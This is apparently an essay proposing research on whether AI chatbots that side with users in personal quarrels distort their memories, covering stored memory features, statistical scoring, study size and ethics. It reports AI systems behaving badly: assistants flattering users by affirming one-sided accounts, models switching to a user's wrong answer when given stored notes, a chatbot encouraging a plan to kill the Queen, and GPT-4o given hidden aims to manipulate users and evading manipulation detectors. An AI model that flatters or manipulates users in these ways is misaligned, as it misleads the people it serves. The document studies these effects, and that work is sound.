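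If gist matters most, Ruth will leave the conversation with a short conclusion, such as that Colin exploits her. Her blame of him should increase right away, while she still remembers the drawer, and her memory should then shift towards that conclusion over the following weeks, as she forgets the details. McGregor and Holmes found this order in their mock lawyers, who shifted blame immediately but showed a memory bias only at six weeks.

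Timing alone cannot show whether retelling or a gist caused the bias, because retelling could also produce a delayed bias, and McGregor and Holmes attributed the one they found mainly to the writing. Which facts change is a better clue, because retelling should mainly strengthen facts that Ruth mentioned, whereas a gist could distort facts that she never brought up.

| | Shared reality | Retelling | Gist |
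|---|---|---|---|
| Affirming assistant compared with an unanswered complaint | More memory bias | The same, if the accounts are equally one-sided | More, if the replies make the conclusion firmer |
| Effect of learning that the assistant agrees with everyone | Bias shrinks or disappears | None | Little, unless the user changes her mind |
| When memory shifts | Within the hour | Soon, perhaps more later | After some weeks |
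| What changes most | The tone of ambiguous facts | Facts the user mentioned | Any fact that bears on the conclusion |

More than one of these processes may operate at once, or none may have much effect on a quarrel that Ruth remembers well and already has a firm view about.

The predictions also differ for an assistant that challenges Ruth. If it tells her that her story seems incomplete, she may lose confidence in her version, as the Cologne students apparently did. Or she may argue back and repeat her case against Colin several times, which would strengthen her memory of the facts that support it.

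### Social support for false memories

Osler explains why a chatbot's agreement might matter even though it didn't witness the conflict. People use one another to check what is real. Someone who hears a ringing noise may ask her partner whether he hears it too, in case it is only her tinnitus. After an argument with a colleague, people look for the same confirmation of what happened and what it meant. Osler argues that a chatbot can seem to provide this confirmation, even to users who know it isn't a person, because it answers like one. A false memory that the chatbot affirms may then feel like something two parties agree on. The transcript may strengthen that feeling, because the user can treat it as proof that somebody endorsed her account.

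A chatbot's confirmation of a user's account is weak evidence because the chatbot builds on whatever the user has told it. In Osler's example, a user asks Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that she says her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts that the inheritance exists and suggests talking to the mother or hiring a lawyer. Osler thinks people can similarly, without meaning to, lead a chatbot to confirm that they were the wronged partner in a break-up or the rational one in a family argument. Better fact-checking would not remove the problem, since an assistant usually has no way to look up what two people said in private.

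Osler's argument is philosophical, and its main case is very different from an ordinary quarrel. Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after a chatbot companion had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. An assessment after his arrest found that he had psychosis, and the chatbot had supported a delusion about who he was, not a memory of a conflict. People can also reinforce each other's false beliefs. Osler notes that a couple who share a false memory may become surer of it by talking it over.

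The argument can be tested. If the social side of the exchange matters, a chatbot that says "Yes, that's what he did" should affect memory more than the same confirmation from something nobody would take for a conversation partner, such as a form that marks entries as accepted. Cheng and colleagues found that a reply changed people's judgement by about the same amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a person. That result fits Osler's view that a chatbot can stand in for a person, but it would also happen if only the content of the reply mattered.

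### Summaries that an assistant stores

An assistant that keeps notes on its users could repeat Ruth's side of the story to her long after the conversation. OpenAI's announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process in ChatGPT that draws on many past chats to build a memory for new ones. OpenAI began introducing the current version on June 4, 2026, according to the technology site Thurrott. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves separate topics during a chat, which can include the people in a user's life.

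Ruth's assistant might store a note that her flatmate avoids paying his share. A month later she asks how to divide the cleaning, and the assistant reminds her that Colin has a history of not doing his part. It has repeated her accusation in its own words and left out the drawer and the internet bill. If she has forgotten what she told the assistant, the reminder may seem like independent confirmation. Nobody seems to have tested whether such reminders change users' memories, but repetition and confusion about sources both contribute to false memories in other settings.

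*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory had stored about 65 people. Only 4% followed an explicit request to remember something, and 52% recorded something psychological, such as a wish, an emotion or a belief. An AI rater judged that 77% of entries stated or paraphrased what the user had written, another 14% followed logically from it, and the remaining 9% had weak support or none. For example, one person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

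Going by these figures, most entries seem faithful to what users write, but that doesn't make them accurate about users' lives. An entry could reproduce Ruth's complaint perfectly and still omit everything she left out.

Stored notes can also make an assistant more agreeable. *PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for assistants with long-term memory, calls replies "memory-induced sycophancy" if they defer to a user's stored beliefs when they should be neutral. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect. They simulated conversations in which a user defended a mistaken view, then asked models a question about it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any background switched to the user's wrong answer.

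| GPT-5.2, moral questions | Switched to the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Received the whole earlier conversation | 5.7% |
| Received notes made by Zep | 18.1% |
| Received notes made by MemOS | 34.3% |
| Received notes made by Mem0 | 41.2% |

Zep, MemOS and Mem0 are commercial programs that add memory to a language model. On questions about science and medicine, the increases were much smaller, from 1.1% with the whole conversation to at most 3.7% with notes. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how these programs select what to keep, since the notes tend to preserve the user's claims and lose the context that corrected them.

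With Mem0, the figure was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistaken view (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the simulated user accepted the criticism. So if Ruth's assistant asked about the drawer and she brushed the question aside, a program like Mem0 might keep her complaint and drop the question. If she admitted that she had held on to the bill, the program would probably keep that admission. Bensal and colleagues did not test the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude, and they measured the models' answers rather than people's memories.

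Users have some control over these notes. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, people can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though the summary may omit details. In both ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) recommends showing users which stored details shaped a reply. ChatGPT now lists some of these sources below its answers. Seeing them might help Ruth notice that the remark about Colin came from her own complaint.

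*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) raises the broader worry that a system with a searchable archive gains authority over a person who has only her fallible memory. Its summaries can then shape how she understands the past. But an archive can also protect memory. Ruth's first message, written on the evening of the quarrel, may be more accurate than anything she could recall two months later. If it mentions the drawer, rereading it would remind her. The risk comes mainly from a summary that keeps her conclusion and discards the rest.

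### A study with a recorded disagreement

To find out which prediction is right, researchers need a conflict that matters to the people in it and a record of what happened. They could film pairs of flatmates, friends or partners discussing a real disagreement for 20 minutes. The memory tests would cover the discussion itself, including who brought up a bill left in a drawer, who admitted what and who insulted whom, because the film would not show how long the bill had been there.

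The researchers choose one member of each pair at random to be the teller. Before talking to anyone else, most tellers write down everything they remember of the discussion, and all tellers divide the blame between themselves and the other person. A randomly chosen minority skips the writing because recalling an event can itself strengthen the memory or fix it in place. Comparing these tellers with the rest would show whether that had happened.

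The researchers then assign the tellers at random to six groups.

| Group | What the teller does |
|---|---|
| Affirming assistant | Describes the disagreement to an assistant that takes her side |
| Neutral assistant | Describes it to an assistant that asks questions and summarises but takes no side |
| Challenging assistant | Describes it to an assistant that questions her account |
| Human listener | Describes it by text to a trained person who takes her side |
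| Writing without a reply | Writes about it for the same length of time |
| Nothing | Spends the time on an unrelated task |

The difference between the affirming and neutral groups shows the effect of agreement if the two assistants are otherwise alike. They should react equally often, be equally warm and write replies of the same length. Neither should add details about the disagreement, because that would mix agreement with suggestion, as Chan and colleagues' chatbot did. Users may take a neutral reply for approval, so researchers should also ask tellers afterwards whether they thought the assistant agreed with them.

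Comparing the affirming group with the group that writes without a reply shows what an agreeable response adds to the effect of telling the story. Everyone in the first five groups should write an opening account before receiving any reply, so that these accounts differ between groups only by chance. Researchers can then count the facts supporting each side in the opening account and in the rest of the conversation. If the affirming assistant changes memory only by drawing out a more one-sided story, these counts should show this.

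The group that does nothing provides a baseline for ordinary forgetting, and the group with a human listener shows whether it matters that the agreement comes from a machine. But because that listener is a trained stranger and not a friend, this group would be more useful for testing whether people respond differently to humans and machines than for testing how an assistant compares with Tom.

A questionnaire alone is not enough to test the role of trust, because people may trust an assistant more as a result of changing their minds. Right after the chat, the researchers could also tell half of the affirming group that the assistant had instructions to agree with whatever they wrote. The memory bias should be smaller in this half if shared reality produces it, but the same in both halves if retelling does, since both have already told the same kind of story.

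All groups take tests of memory and judgement on the same day, one week later and six to eight weeks later. The last test matches the delay at which McGregor and Holmes found a memory bias. Some people in each group should take only that test, in case taking the earlier ones affects the result. The researchers should also vary whether the questions about blame or memory come first.

The other member of each pair takes the same tests but has no conversation as part of the study. Comparing the two accounts shows whether the teller's story has moved away from her partner's, and whether both have forgotten the same things, which would point to ordinary forgetting. The partner can also point out moments that an outsider would overlook, such as a remark that sounded harmless but referred to an old hurt. When the two accounts disagree, researchers use the film to determine who is right. Flatmates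 and couples will go on talking between tests, so researchers must ask both people how often they have discussed the conflict since.

### Scoring what people recall

Before anyone scores the recall tests, outside readers list the facts in each discussion's transcript and mark each one as favouring the teller, the other person or neither. Two coders then compare the teller's written recall with this list and mark each statement as correct, distorted or absent from the film.

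The coders must not know which group a teller was in or when she took the test, so that their expectations don't influence the scores (blind coding). Somebody else should first remove phrases that would reveal the group, such as "as the chatbot pointed out".

A simple measure of bias is the share of favourable facts a teller recalls minus the share of unfavourable ones. If Ruth recalls six of ten facts that favour her and three of ten that favour Colin, her score is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. This score is useful only when compared with her score on the first recall test and with the other groups' scores, because she may have noticed more of the facts that favour her during the argument.

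The coders should also rate the tone of the whole account, as the Cologne researchers did, because a listener's agreement may mainly change its tone, while retelling changes which facts people recall.

### Better memory or a greater willingness to say yes

In the recognition test, half the statements favour the teller and half favour the other person, and half of each kind are false. For the argument in the kitchen, a true statement in Colin's favour would be that Ruth called him a parasite. A false statement in Ruth's favour might be that Colin admitted he had never meant to pay. Outside readers should check beforehand that the false statements favouring one side are as plausible as those favouring the other.

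A hit is a true statement that the person accepts, and a false alarm is a false statement that she accepts. Researchers can combine the rates of both into two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.88 becomes 1.175 and 0.35 becomes −0.385. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling true statements from false ones. A negative c means she tends to say yes, and a positive c means she tends to say no.

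Suppose Ruth accepts 88% of the true statements that favour her and 35% of the false ones. She accepts 65% of the true unfavourable statements and 12% of the false ones.

- Favourable: d′ = 1.175 − (−0.385) = 1.56, and c = −0.5(1.175 − 0.385) = −0.395.
- Unfavourable: d′ = 0.385 − (−1.175) = 1.56, and c = −0.5(0.385 − 1.175) = +0.395.

She is equally good at telling true from false on both sides of the argument, but she is more willing to accept whatever favours her. This raises her hit rate for her own side, which could be mistaken for better memory of it. Another person could have the same hit rates for a different reason.

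| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, favourable statements | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.56 | −0.395 |
| Ruth, unfavourable statements | 0.65 | 0.12 | 1.56 | +0.395 |
| Second person, favourable statements | 0.88 | 0.12 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Second person, unfavourable statements | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0 |

The second person really is better at telling true statements from false ones when the facts favour her. We can tell her apart from Ruth only by how each responds to the false statements.

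Ruth may say yes because she is guessing in her own favour, or because favourable statements feel familiar to her whether or not they are true. A conversation that left her with a one-sided gist could well produce that feeling, and most people would call the result a change in memory. We cannot tell from c which explanation is right, because the formulas give the same figures whether every favourable statement feels more familiar by the same amount or she lowers her standard for accepting them.

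On a short test, somebody may accept all ten statements of one kind, which makes the proportion 1 and z infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the number of statements, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or 0.955. Researchers also need new statements for each test, because a false statement that people read in the first week may seem familiar in the seventh.

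### Sources and rewards

Whenever a teller accepts a statement, the researchers should ask whether she remembers it from the discussion, from what she wrote, from the listener's reply or from thinking about it later. Some tellers will make mistakes in their opening accounts, and the affirming assistant will treat those mistakes as true. This source test would show whether these tellers later remember those mistaken details as part of the discussion, and whether they do so more often than tellers who made similar mistakes with a neutral assistant.

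To separate what people remember from what they choose to report at the last test, researchers could first collect an unpaid account. They could then offer £1 for each further fact that the film confirms and, to discourage guessing, deduct £1 for each added claim that it contradicts. If people who used the affirming assistant add more unfavourable facts than the other groups do, part of their apparent memory bias was a bias in reporting.

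### How long a change lasts

Persistence is the later effect divided by the immediate one. For example, if users of the affirming assistant put ten percentage points more blame on the other person than users of the neutral one on the first day, and four points more after seven weeks, persistence is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

Persistence estimates can be very imprecise. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, about 15% of AI's effect on attitudes remained, but the later effect had a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points. Even if the immediate effect of 12.9 points were exact, persistence could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* describes a 2003 experiment by Druckman and Nelson in which an effect on support for a bill fell from 0.71 scale points to 0.41 in ten days, a persistence of 58%. However, about half the sample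 did not return, and the later effect did not differ significantly from zero or from 0.71.

Another method uses more of the data. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) defines persistence as the fraction of the immediate effect that remains, and estimates it from the relation between immediate and later changes instead of comparing the groups again at the end. Costello and colleagues used a version of this method in their work on conspiracy theories. They predicted each person's later belief from the same person's beliefs before and straight after the conversation:

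later score = a + b × (score straight after) + g × (score before)

The coefficient b estimates how much of an immediate change persists. By this estimate, about 12% of the change in belief about the killing of Charlie Kirk carried over to beliefs about the later attack on a church, although a direct comparison of the groups had found no effect. Costello and colleagues treat the 12% as only suggestive. The figure includes changes from any cause, and something that happened during the session could affect both later scores.

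In this study, persistence works better for judgement than for memory. Persistence is the later effect divided by the immediate effect, and the gist prediction is that memory will hardly change on the first day. Dividing by a number close to zero gives a meaningless result. If the memory bias grew from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.20, for example, persistence would be 10. Researchers should therefore report the size of the memory bias at each test and calculate persistence only where there is a clear immediate effect.

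### How many people the study needs

The study should be able to detect an effect of d = 0.2, meaning that two groups' averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. The differences that Ibrahim and colleagues found between their affirming and neutral groups were about this size, although they concerned satisfaction and preferences, not memory. With the usual two-sided 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people in each group is:

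n = 2(1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would take 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.04, or about 393 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.4, like the one Pinelli and colleagues found with two listeners, would take 99 per group.

The affirming group needs twice as many people, because half of them learn that the assistant agrees with everyone. The study therefore needs the equivalent of seven groups, or 2,751 tellers and as many partners, plus extra people to make up for those who skip some of the tests.

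Dropout further raises the number of tellers needed. Costello and colleagues questioned 84% of the relevant participants again after about a month in one experiment and 58% after two months in another. With 58% retention, researchers would have to start with 678 tellers per group, or 4,746 in all. A single laboratory is unlikely to film that many pairs.

Dropout can also bias the results, for example if pairs who fall out stop answering. Costello and colleagues checked for such bias by giving more weight to participants who resembled those who dropped out. With this weighting, their estimated reduction in general belief in conspiracy theories fell from 3.3 points to 2.3 and was no longer statistically significant.

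A more realistic first study would include only the affirming assistant, the neutral assistant and writing without a reply. It would need 1,179 tellers, before allowing for dropout, and would test the main disagreement between shared reality and retelling. If scores on the first recall test correlate at 0.6 with later scores, adjusting for them would reduce the number needed in each group from 393 to about 252. Researchers should name the most important comparison in advance, since a study with many groups and several tests will produce some differences by chance.

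### Privacy and debriefing

Because a conversation about a quarrel always contains information about somebody else, both people in each pair should consent to the filming, the tests and the use of an AI system, and either should be able to have the recording deleted. Researchers should not film couples at risk of violence, because one partner might punish the other for what came up.

Dash and colleagues found personal data, as defined by European law, in 28% of the ChatGPT memories they studied. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants. OpenAI may also use chats from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. To protect privacy, the proposed study should use its own chat page, remove names, keep no memory between sessions, and get the provider's agreement not to train on the conversations. Keeping no memory would also prevent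 stored notes from exposing some tellers to their own complaints again, an effect the researchers could test separately.

Cheng and colleagues debriefed their participants in the same session, telling them what the researchers had done and why, but this study would have to leave most tellers without a full explanation for up to eight weeks. During that time, a teller might end a friendship or refuse to apologise partly because an assistant had told her she was right.

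Researchers can reduce that risk without revealing the design. They can explain in the consent form that some assistants will agree with participants or question them no matter what they say, and that none of the replies are advice. They can exclude disagreements over matters such as divorce or child custody. At the one-week test, they can ask participants whether they are about to make a serious decision because of the conversation, and immediately debrief those who are.

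After the last test, the researchers should tell all tellers what instructions their assistant had and offer to show them the film. This may not undo a change in judgement, since rereading the facts did not do so for McGregor and Holmes's students. The researchers should therefore ask about blame again after the debriefing, to check on the participants' welfare and to find out whether learning the truth helps.

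### What chat logs can and cannot show

Chat logs are much cheaper than filmed arguments, and they show how people describe conflicts when no researcher is present. Dash and colleagues obtained theirs through data donation. Participants used their right under European law to request a copy of their ChatGPT history and gave it to the researchers. With enough logs, researchers could measure how often assistants affirm accounts of quarrels, and check whether users later repeat an assistant's wording as their own and whether a story changes from one conversation to the next.

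A log doesn't show what happened in the quarrel, or what the user remembers but leaves out. If Ruth's story becomes harsher over a month, she may remember the quarrel differently, or she may have learned what kind of story gets a sympathetic reply. Logs also lack a comparison group, and people who keep returning to an affirming assistant may have been angrier from the start.

Even changes in belief are hard to infer from a conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters, including relationships. In some groups the model had a hidden aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. Participants rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Language models' predictions of the change in belief, based on the dialogue, correlated with the real change at only about 0.3 to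 0.5, accounting for 9% to 25% of the variation. Scores from existing methods for detecting manipulation did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved.

Logs would be more useful combined with a memory test. Researchers could ask people who donate their chat histories to describe, without looking at the chat, a quarrel they first discussed with an assistant two months earlier. They could then compare the new account with the first message. To learn whether the assistant's agreement caused any difference, they would have to randomly assign users to more or less affirming versions of the assistant before the first conversation.
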